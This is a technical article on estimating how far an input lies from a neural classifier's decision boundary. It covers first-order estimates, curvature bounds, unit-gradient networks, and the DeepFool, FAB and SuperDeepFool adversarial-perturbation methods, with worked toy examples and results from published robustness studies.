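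In the toy classifier with the gap x₁² + 2x₂, the length error at (1, 1) is 1.06 − 1.41 = −0.35 and the direction error is 1.41 − 1.23 = 0.18. They partly cancel, leaving the estimate 0.17 too low. At (0, −3), the length error is zero because the slope is constant along the gradient direction, which is vertical there. The direction error alone makes the estimate 0.76 too high.

### The length error

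Let g be the gap over one rival at x and s the L2 norm of its gradient. Let κ be the gap's second derivative along the gradient line. After a move of length t along that line, the gap is approximately

g − st + κt²/2.

The gap falls at the rate s − κt. If κ is positive the slope flattens, and the crossing is farther away than the estimate. If κ is negative the slope steepens and the crossing is nearer. Setting the expression to zero and taking the smaller positive root gives

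t = 2g / (s + √(s² − 2κg)).

The square root is the slope at the crossing, so this formula divides the gap by the average of the slopes at the two ends of the path. The one-step estimate, g/s, uses the slope at x for both ends.

| Gap | Slope at x | Second derivative | One-step estimate | Slope at the crossing | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.368 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.265 |
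| 0.6 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | 1.48 | 0.483 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | – | None |

In the last row, the gap falls to 0.1 after one unit and then rises again. The estimate is 0.6, but the line never reaches the boundary. The boundary may still be close in another direction.

If this quadratic has a crossing, the distance to it is at most twice the estimate. Overestimates have no similar limit. With a gap of 1, a slope of 0.01 and a second derivative of −1, the estimate is 100 but the crossing is at 1.40. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a form of gradient masking, because high curvature lets a small gradient grow quickly nearby.

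### Bounds on the true distance

The second derivative along one line cannot bound the true distance, because the gap may bend more sharply in other directions or farther from x. Suppose instead that the second derivative is at most M in size, in every direction and at every input. For a step of length d, the gap can fall fastest if the step follows the gradient and the slope steepens at the rate M all the way. The gap after any such step is therefore at least g − sd − Md²/2. Along the gradient line, it is at most g − sd + Md²/2. Solving for zero in both cases gives

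2g / (s + √(s² + 2Mg)) ≤ true distance ≤ 2g / (s + √(s² − 2Mg)).

The upper bound exists only if s² ≥ 2Mg. With a gap of 0.3, a slope of 1 and M = 1, the bounds are 0.265 and 0.368, which match the two crossings in the table. The bounds now hold for any path to the boundary, so they also cover the direction error.

The estimate equals 2g / (s + s), so it always lies between the bounds. How far apart they are depends only on the ratio Mg/s²:

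| Mg/s² | Lower bound ÷ estimate | Upper bound ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | None |
| 10 | 0.36 | None |

As x approaches the boundary, g tends to zero. If the gradient at the boundary is not zero, s² stays away from zero, so the ratio Mg/s² tends to zero and both bounds converge on the estimate. The relative error is then at most about Mg/(2s²). Cubing the gap of a linear classifier makes the gradient zero at the boundary, so the condition fails and the estimate stays at a third of the true distance. If the second derivative at x replaces M, the ratio in this example is 2/3 at every input.

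In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derive both bounds for every L_p norm, measuring the gradient in the dual norm. For several classes, they take the smallest lower bound over all rival classes and the smallest upper bound over those that have one. Their M limits how fast the gradient can change as the input moves away from x, so the second derivative doesn't have to exist everywhere. They still assume a continuous gradient, which excludes ReLU networks because their gradient jumps between linear regions.

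The lower bound is still useful where the estimate fails completely. For the gap 1 − x⁴ at x = 0, the estimate is infinite, but the true distance is 1. The second derivative is at most 12 in size between −1 and 1, so the lower bound is √(2/12), or about 0.41. The limit on the second derivative only needs to hold within some radius of x, provided that the lower bound does not exceed that radius. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly relates robustness to the second derivatives throughout a ball around the input.

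### How much curvature networks have

It is hard to find a small enough M. Entesari and colleagues calculate M layer by layer. When one function feeds into another, the curvature bound for the combination is the inner function's bound times the outer function's largest slope, plus the outer function's bound times the square of the inner function's largest slope (in L2). The result can grow quickly with depth. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that deep networks trained without a curvature penalty can have large curvature bounds, which may make the distances it can certify for them small.

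Entesari and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 with such a penalty. It classified 56.19% of the test images correctly. They used the lower bound to prove that 47.16% of the images were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With the upper bound, they proved that another class lay within that radius for 645 of the 10,000 images, so the true percentage was at most 49.74%. An attack lowered this maximum to 48.46%.

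That is a narrow range, but the upper bound existed for only 808 images at any radius, about 14% of those the network classified correctly. For the rest, 2Mg was larger than s² for every rival, even though training had penalized curvature. The one-step estimate may still have been good for those images, because M is a worst-case limit and the gap may bend far less on the way to the boundary. In the toy classifier at (1, 1), for example, M is 2 and the upper bound does not exist, yet the gradient line crosses the boundary at 1.41.

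Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) that training on adversarial examples greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around the inputs and makes the network behave more linearly. The one-step estimate should therefore be more accurate for these networks, although the curvature of the loss is not the same as that of a logit gap.

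Curvature also varies with direction. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measured how far an MNIST network's input could move before the last hidden layer departed from its linear approximation at the starting point. After training, the approximation held about three times as far in the directions where the layer was least sensitive as in those where it was most sensitive. A logit gap's gradient tends to point in sensitive directions, so the formula may rely on the linear approximation in the directions where it fails soonest.

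The same formula is very accurate in one computer vision problem. To check whether a point in one photograph matches a point in another, programs measure how far both points would have to move to satisfy a geometric constraint. They usually approximate this distance with the Sampson error, which is the constraint's value divided by the norm of its gradient. Rydell, Torres and Larsson (2024) prove in *Revisiting Sampson Approximations for Geometric Estimation Problems* that, for quadratic constraints, the true distance is at most twice this estimate if s² > 2g|κ|, the condition that guarantees a crossing in the expansion above.

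One test compared the first-order estimate with the exact distance on about 5,000 pairs of photographs of the British Museum. The results imply an average error of about 0.001 pixel, if every error above 0.1 pixel counts as 0.1. As the theory predicts, errors grew with Mg/s², where M is the curvature, g is the gap and s is the slope. Matched points already nearly satisfy the geometric constraint between the photographs, so g is tiny. But training a classifier increases the logit gaps of ordinary images, and nothing keeps Mg/s² small for them.

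### The direction error

The shortest path from x to a smooth boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient at the nearest boundary point. The one-step estimate uses the gradient at x, which may point in a different direction. In the toy classifier, the gradient is (2, 2) at (1, 1) but about (0.95, 2) at the nearest boundary point, (0.47, −0.11). These directions are 20 degrees apart.

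If the boundary were flat, moving at an angle θ to the shortest path would multiply the distance to the boundary by 1/cos θ, an increase of 6% at 20 degrees. The actual increase is 15% because the boundary curves away from the gradient line.

Near the boundary, the angle between the two gradients shrinks roughly in proportion to the remaining distance. For small angles, 1/cos θ is about 1 + θ²/2, so the relative direction error shrinks with the square of the distance. The relative length error shrinks only in proportion to the distance. Moving the input from (1, 1) straight towards its nearest boundary point shows the difference:

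| True distance | One-step estimate | Gradient-line distance | Length error ÷ true distance | Direction error ÷ true distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.230 | 1.061 | 1.414 | −29% | 15% |
| 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.509 | −7% | 1.8% |
| 0.100 | 0.0991 | 0.1001 | −0.9% | 0.06% |

At a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, almost all the remaining error is in the length. This pattern holds only once the gradient points roughly towards the nearest part of the boundary, which it does not at (0, −3).

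The function f(x) = ‖x‖₂² − 1 has no direction error, because its boundary is the sphere of radius 1 and its gradient, 2x, points straight out from the centre. At radius 0.5, |f(x)| is 0.75 and the slope is 1, so the estimate is 0.75, but the true distance is 0.5. The estimate is too large because the slope rises to 2 at the boundary. Dividing |f(x)| by the average slope of 1.5 gives the true distance. At radius 2, |f(x)| is 3 and the slope is 4, so the estimate is again 0.75, but the true distance is 1. This estimate is too small because the slope falls to 2 at the boundary.

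The second derivative of this function is 2 in every direction. With M = 2, the lower bound at radius 0.5 is exactly 0.5 and the upper bound at radius 2 is exactly 1. So neither bound can be improved in general without knowing more than g, s and M.

### Functions whose output is the distance

The function ‖x‖₂ − 1 has the same boundary as ‖x‖₂² − 1, but its gradient has norm 1 everywhere except at the centre, where it is undefined. It is a signed distance function, meaning that its value is the distance to the boundary with a sign for the side (−0.5 at radius 0.5 and 1 at radius 2). Wherever an input has a single nearest boundary point, a signed distance function's gradient has norm 1 and points along the line through that point, so the one-step estimate is exact in both length and direction.

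The distance function's gradient has norm 1 because a short move directly away from the nearest boundary point increases the distance by the length of the move, and no move can change the distance by more than its own length. The function has a crease, where it is not differentiable, at inputs with several nearest boundary points. For the toy classifier's boundary, one crease runs down the vertical axis through (0, −3).

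A signed distance function can still be curved. *S4R* (2026), a paper on simulating collisions between solid objects, notes that the function's second derivative is zero along the shortest path to the boundary but can become very large perpendicular to that path near a crease. With a large M, the bounds above would allow a large error even though the estimate is exact.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove that practically any two-class decision boundary is the zero set of a function whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, so requiring unit gradients does not limit the shape of the boundary. They also trained a network whose slope cannot exceed 1 to reproduce the signed distance to a snowflake-shaped, almost fractal curve. They could calculate the correct distances for that curve in advance, whereas in ordinary classification the best boundary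 is not known beforehand.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, design networks in which the gap between any two logits has a gradient of L2 norm 1. Every denominator in the one-step estimate is then 1, so the class with the second-highest logit is also the nearest class, and the gap between its logit and the highest one is the distance to the boundary. The only smooth functions with a unit gradient on the whole input space are linear, so their networks have unit gradients almost everywhere, with kinks where the gradient changes direction.

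In Brau and colleagues' network, each hidden layer has a derivative matrix J with JJᵀ = I, which preserves the length of a gradient during backpropagation. ReLUs don't satisfy this condition because their slope is zero for negative inputs. The absolute value function does, since its slope is always 1 or −1, and so do activations that sort pairs of values. In the last layer, the weight vectors of any two classes differ by a vector of length 1. The network omits batch normalization and skip connections. Its layers also cannot have more outputs than inputs, so it rearranges blocks of pixels into extra channels as the image shrinks.

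The gap can never change faster than the input moves, so it cannot exceed the true distance, but it can be smaller. For example, the function 0.5 + |x − 1| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kink, and its value at x = 0 is 1.5, but it never reaches zero. Along a path that crosses many kinks, the gap can likewise grow again after shrinking.

Brau and colleagues compared this kind of network on CIFAR-10 with three other designs that limit the slope to 1 without fixing it there. They divided the distance that each network guarantees by the distance that a separate search found:

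| Network | Accuracy, normalized inputs | Guaranteed ÷ found | Accuracy, raw inputs | Guaranteed ÷ found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 78.7% | 0.26 | 66.4% | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 79.0% | 0.44 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| LipConvNet5 | 78.0% | 0.52 | 68.8% | 0.58 |
| Unitary-gradient, four versions | 71.9–72.7% | 0.96 | 70.4–70.6% | 0.70–0.71 |

With normalized inputs, the output of the unitary-gradient networks was on average 96% of the distance found, but accuracy was about six percentage points lower. With raw inputs, the search had to stay within the pixel range, which can only lengthen the distance, so the lower ratio there does not necessarily mean that the networks were further from a signed distance function. In both cases the search may also have missed a shorter perturbation, so the true ratios could be higher. Enlarging the images to 256 × 256 pixels raised accuracy on raw inputs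 to 78.5%, because the later layers then had more spatial detail.

### Estimates and certificates

For an ordinary network, the one-step estimate is not a certificate, meaning a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. It uses the gradient at a single point, and the gradient may be larger elsewhere. A certificate has to bound the gradient over a whole ball around x. Hein and Andriushchenko divide the gap by the largest gradient norm in the ball, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends their guarantee to ReLU networks. For the function ‖x‖₂² − 1 at radius 0.5, the largest gradient norm within 0.5 of the input is 2, so the certified distance is 0.75 / 2 = 0.375. This is below the true distance of 0.5, while the one-step estimate of 0.75 is above it. The CLEVER score is not a certificate either, because it is computed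 from sampled gradients, which may not include the largest one in the ball.

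## Improving the estimate by line search and repeated linearization

A few more passes through the network can correct much of the one-step estimate's error. A line search finds where the gradient line crosses the boundary, which removes the length error. Repeated linearization can also correct the direction, but only if each iteration takes the original input into account, which DeepFool's iterations do not.

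The methods give different results on a small two-class example. Let the gap be f(x, y) = 2 − x − y² and start from (0, 1), where f is 1. The gradient there is (−1, −2), with norm √5, so the one-step estimate is 1/√5, or 0.447. This step overshoots the boundary, ending at (0.2, 1.4), where f is −0.16. The nearest boundary point is (0.134, 1.366), and the true distance is 0.390.

### Searching along the gradient line

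The gradient line from (0, 1) consists of the points (s, 1 + 2s), where f equals 1 − 5s − 4s². On this line, f reaches zero at s = 0.175, a distance of 0.392 from (0, 1). The step length therefore accounts for 0.055 of the estimate's error, and the direction for only 0.002.

A network has no such formula for the gap along a line, but one forward pass gives the gap at any single point. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini et al., 2022) finds the crossing by bisection. The method starts with an upper limit on the length, halves it several times, and keeps the shortest length at which the rival scores higher. The line crosses the boundary somewhere between zero and that length. The method then tests the midpoint of this interval, keeps the half where the gap has opposite signs at the two ends, and repeats. With an upper limit of 1 in the example,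 the initial halving stops at 0.5, and four rounds of bisection narrow the crossing to between 0.375 and 0.406.

The gap can fall, rise and fall again along the line, so ordinary bisection may converge to any of the crossings. The initial halving makes bisection more likely to find the nearest crossing but does not guarantee it, because the line could enter and leave another class between two tested points. The estimated distance would then be too large.

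### A bound on the direction error

Brau and colleagues prove that a line search cannot be far wrong close to the boundary. Let d be the true distance, t the gradient-line distance and α an angle below 45°. There is a radius σ such that, for every input within σ of the boundary,

d ≤ t ≤ 2 cos(α) d.

The left-hand inequality always holds, because the line ends on the boundary. The right-hand one holds because, close to the boundary, the gradient at x is within an angle α of the gradient at the nearest boundary point, p, and the boundary near p is almost flat. Within distance d of p, the boundary stays inside a slab that extends βd on either side of the tangent plane, for some β between 0 and 1.

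In the worst case, the gradient line leaves x at the full angle α and has to reach the far side of the slab, where the other class is certain to score higher. It covers a perpendicular distance of d + βd, so its length is at most

(1 + β) d / cos α.

The line must also end within distance d of p, because the slab constrains the boundary only within that distance. This requires β ≤ cos 2α. The theorem uses the largest allowed value, β = cos 2α. Since 1 + cos 2α = 2 cos² α, the bound becomes 2 cos(α) d.

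Since α is below 45°, the factor 2 cos α lies between √2 and 2. A smaller angle gives a larger factor because the theorem pairs it with a thicker slab. The lower bound of √2 comes from this pairing, not from a limit on line search. The proof also works with a thinner slab, and (1 + β)/cos α approaches 1 as both α and β shrink.

The size of the neighbourhood depends on the ratio R, the smallest gradient norm near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative there. Brau and colleagues show that the angle condition holds within R(1 − cos α)/2 of the boundary and the slab condition within 2βR. Setting these two radii equal gives a factor of about 1.461 within 0.135R. Choosing the smallest α and β that the same two results allow at each distance gives tighter factors closer in:

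| Distance from the boundary | Gradient-line distance ÷ true distance, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.135R | 1.46 |
| 0.1R | 1.31 |
| 0.05R | 1.14 |
| 0.01R | 1.03 |

These bounds are conservative. In the parabola example, the gradient norm is at least 1 and the largest second derivative is 2, so R is 0.5 and the first row covers only inputs within 0.067 of the boundary. The input (0, 1) is nearly six times that far from the boundary, yet its gradient-line distance exceeds the true distance by only 0.6%.

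The theorem assumes that the gap has derivatives of every order, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary is bounded. The last assumption is mild, because it can be met by changing the function far from any real image. Smoothness is a bigger problem for ReLU networks. Brau and colleagues suggest treating the network as a quantized version of a smooth function, but a smooth function that closely follows the network's kinks has very large second derivatives there, which makes R very small. Their faster search uses the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival, which has additional kinks wherever the strongest rival changes. Running one search per rival avoids these additional kinks, and the result then holds within the smallest radius for any pair of classes.

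If σ were known, a gradient-line distance t above 2 cos(α) ε would prove that no perturbation shorter than ε changes the prediction, provided the input is within σ of the boundary. Checking that t is below σ would be enough to establish this condition, because d ≤ t. But σ depends on derivatives near the whole boundary, which Brau and colleagues acknowledge are hard to obtain for deep networks. They estimate σ from test images instead, so the guarantee is not proven for new images.

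### DeepFool step by step

For any number of classes, the L2 version of DeepFool works as follows:

1. Set x₀ = x and let c be the predicted class at x₀.
2. At the current point xᵢ, compute the gap gₖ(xᵢ) and its gradient for every rival k.
3. Choose the rival l with the smallest |gₖ(xᵢ)| / ‖∇gₖ(xᵢ)‖₂.
4. Step to that rival's linearized boundary: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − gₗ(xᵢ) ∇gₗ(xᵢ) / ‖∇gₗ(xᵢ)‖₂².
5. If the network still predicts c at xᵢ₊₁, go back to line 2. Otherwise, add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

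The nearest rival class can change from one step to the next. The algorithm stops whenever the predicted class changes, even if the new class is not the one used to compute the step.

Each step is exact for a linear classifier that matches the network at xᵢ. That classifier predicts c at the points z where

gₖ(xᵢ) + ∇gₖ(xᵢ) · (z − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every rival k.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write this condition with z instead of z − xᵢ, which misplaces the hyperplanes. At (0, 1) in the parabola example, the correct line is 3 − x − 2y = 0, but their version gives 1 − x − 2y = 0, which puts (0, 1) on the other class's side. The error does not affect the algorithm, because the formula for the step is correct.

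DeepFool adds the extra 2% because its steps often approach the boundary without crossing it. For the toy classifier with gap x₁² + 2x₂, the first three steps from (1, 1) have lengths 1.06, 0.27 and 0.002. This gap is convex, so it is never below its linearization and every step stops short of the boundary. In exact arithmetic, the loop would never end. An implementation should therefore include the overshoot when it checks the class, or limit the number of steps.

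The parabola's gap is concave, so the first step crosses the boundary instead, and DeepFool stops without linearizing again. Its distance is therefore the one-step estimate, 0.447. The overshoot lengthens this to 0.456, which is 17% more than the true distance.

### The link to Newton's method

Newton's method solves an equation by replacing the function with its linearization, solving that, and repeating. The boundary between two classes is defined by one equation, f(x) = 0, with as many unknowns as the input has values, so each linearization has a hyperplane of solutions instead of the single solution it would have with one unknown. DeepFool takes the solution nearest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify this as Newton's method for underdetermined systems, or the normal flow method.

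The comparison explains why DeepFool needs so few steps. Suppose that the second derivative is at most M in size and the gradient norm is at least m in the region that the steps pass through. After a step of length sᵢ, the remaining gap is at most M sᵢ²/2, so

sᵢ₊₁ ≤ M sᵢ² / (2m).

In the toy classifier, M and m are both 2, so each step is at most half the square of the one before. Convergence follows if M s₀/(2m) is below 1 and the region is large enough to contain the steps. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves convergence from the same inequality. But its condition on the region's radius differs between the statement and the proof, and both versions depend on the pixel units, which a correct condition would not.

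Repeated linearization may not converge to the boundary point nearest the original input x₀. After the first step, each update uses only the current point, not x₀. Each step is the shortest from the current point to the linearized boundary, but the sum of the steps may not be the shortest path from x₀ to the true boundary. The shortest path would meet the boundary at a right angle, but in the toy classifier, DeepFool's total displacement meets it at 28 degrees from the perpendicular.

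### DeepFool's results in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the slower optimization method of Szegedy and colleagues. The figures are average L2 perturbation lengths as a share of the image's length. The last two rows are for ImageNet networks, on which they did not run the slower method:

| Network | DeepFool | Time | FGSM | Time | Szegedy and colleagues | Time |
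|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 110 ms | 1.0 | 20 ms | 0.25 | > 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 50 ms | 0.39 | 10 ms | 0.12 | > 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 1,100 ms | 0.12 | 180 ms | 0.024 | > 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 220 ms | 0.13 | 50 ms | 0.039 | > 7 s |
| CaffeNet | 0.0027 | 510 ms | 0.035 | 50 ms | – | – |
| GoogLeNet | 0.0019 | 800 ms | 0.047 | 80 ms | – | – |

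The times are per image, on a 2015 laptop for the first four networks and a GTX 750 Ti graphics card for the last two. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps.

All three methods give upper bounds on the true distance when they succeed, so the method with the smallest average is the most accurate. DeepFool matched or improved on the slow method in a small fraction of the time. Its lead over FGSM is less informative because FGSM's steps suit L∞, not L2. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's in L2, a wider gap than in L∞.

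A loose bound can also distort comparisons between networks. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned the Network in Network model on FGSM examples, measuring robustness with FGSM exaggerated the effect and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass through the training data.

### Projecting the original input again

One change to the update corrects the direction as well as the length. Linearize at the current point xᵢ, as DeepFool does, but then project the original input x₀ onto the resulting hyperplane instead of projecting xᵢ. The distance from x₀ to that hyperplane is

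|g(xᵢ) + ∇g(xᵢ) · (x₀ − xᵢ)| / ‖∇g(xᵢ)‖₂.

In the parabola example, DeepFool's first step ends at (0.2, 1.4), where f is −0.16 and the gradient is (−1, −2.8). For the second linearization, at this point, the numerator is −0.16 + 0.2 + 1.12 = 1.16 and the gradient norm is 2.973, so the estimated distance is 0.3902, compared with a true distance of 0.3898. The projection is (0.131, 1.367), close to the nearest boundary point, and a third linearization gives the true distance to five decimal places.

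Structural engineers have a closely related problem. They describe uncertain loads and strengths as random variables, rescale them so that the average case is at the origin, and define a function G that is negative when the structure fails. OpenTURNS's *FORM approximation* defines the design point as the point on the failure boundary closest to the origin. The design point's distance from the origin gives an approximate probability of failure.

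The usual way to find the design point is the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler (HLRF) iteration, which TUM's *First-Order Reliability Method* describes as a gradient-based search. With full steps, it is the same re-projection. Haukaas (2024), in *FOSM & FORM*, calls the update "sequential linearization". Each step linearizes G at the current point, then projects the origin onto the resulting plane. Putting the origin at x₀ turns his distance formula into the one above.

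Haukaas also shows why linearizing at the boundary is better than linearizing at the starting point. For a structure with strength R and load S, the functions R − S, ln(R/S) and 1 − S/R are all zero exactly when R = S. Linearizing them at the average values of R and S gives distances of 1.15, 0.92 and 1.13. Linearizing them at a boundary point gives the same tangent plane, and therefore the same distance, for all three. The one-step estimate for a classifier depends on the choice of scores in the same way that the first three distances depend on the choice of function.

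HLRF does not always converge. Gong and Yi (2011), in *A robust iterative algorithm for structural reliability analysis*, warn that it may fail if the surface is highly nonlinear at the design point. Near the solution, each full step multiplies the sideways error by roughly the true distance times the boundary's curvature, so full steps move away from the solution if this product is above 1. In the parabola example the product is 0.03, and the error almost vanishes after one step. From (1, 1) in the toy classifier it is 0.91, so the error shrinks slowly, and it changes sides at every step because the boundary curves away from the input. After five linearizations the estimated distance is 1.21, compared with a true distance of 1.23.

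Shorter steps prevent this. Haukaas lists Armijo's rule, which tries a full step, then a half, then a quarter, until the step makes enough progress. With half steps in the toy classifier, the third linearization already gives 1.230.

### FAB and SuperDeepFool

FAB combines the two projections. At each iteration, Croce and Hein project both the current point and the original input onto the same linearized boundary and take a weighted average of the results. The original input's weight α is

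α = min(‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ_orig‖), α_max),

where ‖δ‖ and ‖δ_orig‖ are the distances from the current point and the original input to that boundary. With α = 0 the step would be essentially DeepFool's, and with α = 1 it would be HLRF's. FAB stays near the DeepFool end, since α_max is 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for a reduced version of ImageNet. The low limit is sensible because the linearization is most accurate near the current point.

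FAB also continues after crossing the boundary, where DeepFool would stop. It records each point that crosses, then moves 10% of the way back towards the original input before continuing. At the end, it searches for the boundary on the segment between the original input and the closest point it recorded. Each of the three search steps assumes that the gap changes linearly between the two ends. In the parabola example, the first step moves 0.16/(0.16 + 1), or 14%, of the way back from (0.2, 1.4) to the original input, which gives a length of 0.386. A second step gives 0.392, the gradient-line distance. The published equation subtracts the two gap sizes in the denominator where it should add them.

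Croce and Hein tested L2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five perturbation sizes each. Average accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten random restarts. In the worst case, accuracy under DeepFool was 91 percentage points higher than under the best attack. Restarts account for part of FAB's advantage, but in a separate L∞ test on one MNIST network, adding the pull towards the original input was enough to improve on DeepFool.

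SuperDeepFool concentrates on the angle at which the perturbation meets the boundary. It runs DeepFool until the class changes, then keeps only the part of the total perturbation r that is parallel to the gap's gradient w at the end point:

r ← (r · w / ‖w‖₂²) w.

If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the class, the algorithm runs DeepFool again from there and repeats the projection. A perturbation that already meets the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest one must, stays the same. Haukaas uses this right-angle condition as one of two convergence tests in structural reliability. The other test is that G is close to zero, and DeepFool is designed to meet only that one.

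Unlike HLRF's update, this projection leaves out the gap's value at the end point, so the two agree only if that point is exactly on the boundary. In the parabola example it is not, and the SuperDeepFool projection shortens the perturbation only from 0.447 to 0.444. The new direction is much better, though, and a line search along it gives 0.390:

| Method | Distance from (0, 1) |
|---|---|
| One-step estimate | 0.447 |
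| DeepFool, before overshoot | 0.447 |
| SuperDeepFool projection | 0.444 |
| Line search along the gradient at (0, 1) | 0.392 |
| Second linearization, projecting the original input | 0.390 |
| SuperDeepFool projection, then line search | 0.390 |
| True distance | 0.390 |

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both kinds of error in DeepFool's results on trained networks. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, most of its perturbations could be shortened by several percent and still change the prediction. The success rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. The average cosine between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point was 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. SuperDeepFool raised the cosine to 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees, so its perturbations were still far from perpendicular to the boundary.

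The median L2 perturbations were also much shorter:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.26 | 0.09 | 14 → 25 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.10 | 19 → 32 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 23 → 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples | 1.36 | 0.80 | 34 → 49 |
| MNIST, robustly trained | 5.31 | 1.37 | 43 → 52 |

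DeepFool's distances were up to about 3.9 times as long as SuperDeepFool's, and the true distances may be shorter still. On the MNIST network, ALMA, a slower attack, found a median distance of 1.26 using 1,000 gradient computations. These results are evidence against the 2015 belief that DeepFool's perturbations are close to minimal, at least for larger and more robust networks.

A final line search removes part of the difference between DeepFool's and SuperDeepFool's perturbation sizes. In a separate test on a wide residual network, it reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16 and SuperDeepFool's from 0.10 to 0.09, so most of DeepFool's excess on that network came from the direction of its perturbations. On one adversarially trained network, the same search reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 1.36 to 1.13, close to SuperDeepFool's 1.09 without a search, so most of the excess there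 came from their length.

### Cost in forward and backward passes

For ten classes, with one backward pass per gap, 15 forward passes per line search and three DeepFool steps, the approximate costs per image are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate, all rivals | 1 | 9 |
| One line search, on the lead over the strongest rival | 16 | 1 |
| One line search per rival | 136 | 9 |
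| DeepFool | 4 | 27 |
| SuperDeepFool, one round | 5 | 28 |
| FAB, 100 iterations from one start | 203 | 900 |

Brau and colleagues give a higher count for DeepFool, about 60 passes in total, because they count a forward pass for every class at every step. Croce and Hein count FAB's gradients for all classes as a single backward pass, which would reduce the 900 in the last row to 100. The gradient counts for SuperDeepFool must also follow another convention or leave out classes, since computing the gradient of every gap once on ImageNet would take 999 backward passes. These counts are more useful for comparing attacks within that study than for predicting running time.

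When there are many classes, most of the computation goes into gradients. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein propose a version of FAB that targets one high-scoring rival class at a time, so the computation per iteration does not depend on the number of classes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured run times of 0.48 seconds for SuperDeepFool, 1.71 for ALMA and 2.33 for FAB, all on the same hardware and a wide residual network for CIFAR-10.

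If DeepFool has already run, a line search back along its total perturbation is the improvement that takes the least computation. It needs no new gradients and can only shorten the perturbation. Improving the direction takes at least one more gradient, computed near the boundary.

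## How far the estimate is from the true distance on trained networks

Measuring the error of a distance estimate requires the true distance, which nobody can compute for most trained networks. Researchers instead compare the estimate with the length of the shortest perturbation that a long optimization finds. That perturbation reaches a real boundary point, so its length is an upper bound on the true distance.

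If the reference distance is too long, underestimates look larger than they are and overestimates look smaller. For example, if it is 10% too long, an estimate that appears to be 20 times too small is actually about 18 times too small, and a gradient-line distance that appears to be 6% too long is actually about 17% too long.

### The quality of reference distances

For small ReLU networks, exact solvers can replace the reference with the true distance. One method, mixed-integer linear programming, gives each ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that a unit's incoming value t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then has to satisfy

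y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ ua and y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these conditions force y = t, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. Every condition is linear, so a solver can minimize the L1 or L∞ distance and prove that no shorter perturbation exists. Other exact methods extend the logical case-splitting of Reluplex, including the one that Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used in 2017 to construct provably minimal adversarial examples.

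*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit of exact methods at about 100,000 activations, but the standard ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 has about 300,000. The linear conditions above also cannot represent smooth activation functions exactly.

When exact solvers are too slow, a certified lower bound can show how far the distance found by an attack might exceed the true distance. In tests by Croce and colleagues, the average distance an attack found was about 2.4 times the certified bound for one MNIST network, but equal to it for a traffic-sign network.

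Attacks with a fixed budget make poor references because nothing makes them stop at the boundary. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a boundary point 0.178 away from one image. An attack on the same image that minimized the loss for the other class within an L2 budget of 0.5 ended 0.494 away, almost 2.8 times as far. The two directions were 12.7 degrees apart, and the line to the attack's result crossed the boundary long before its end. A line search along it would therefore have removed most of the excess distance.

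### Large underestimates in a network with smooth activations

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested the one-step estimate and the gradient-line distance on a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers that separated ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its activation was the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, and training adjusted the curve's steepness for each layer. The inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients per image rather than pixels. These coefficients describe patterns of light and dark at different scales. The network classified 84.05% of test images correctly.

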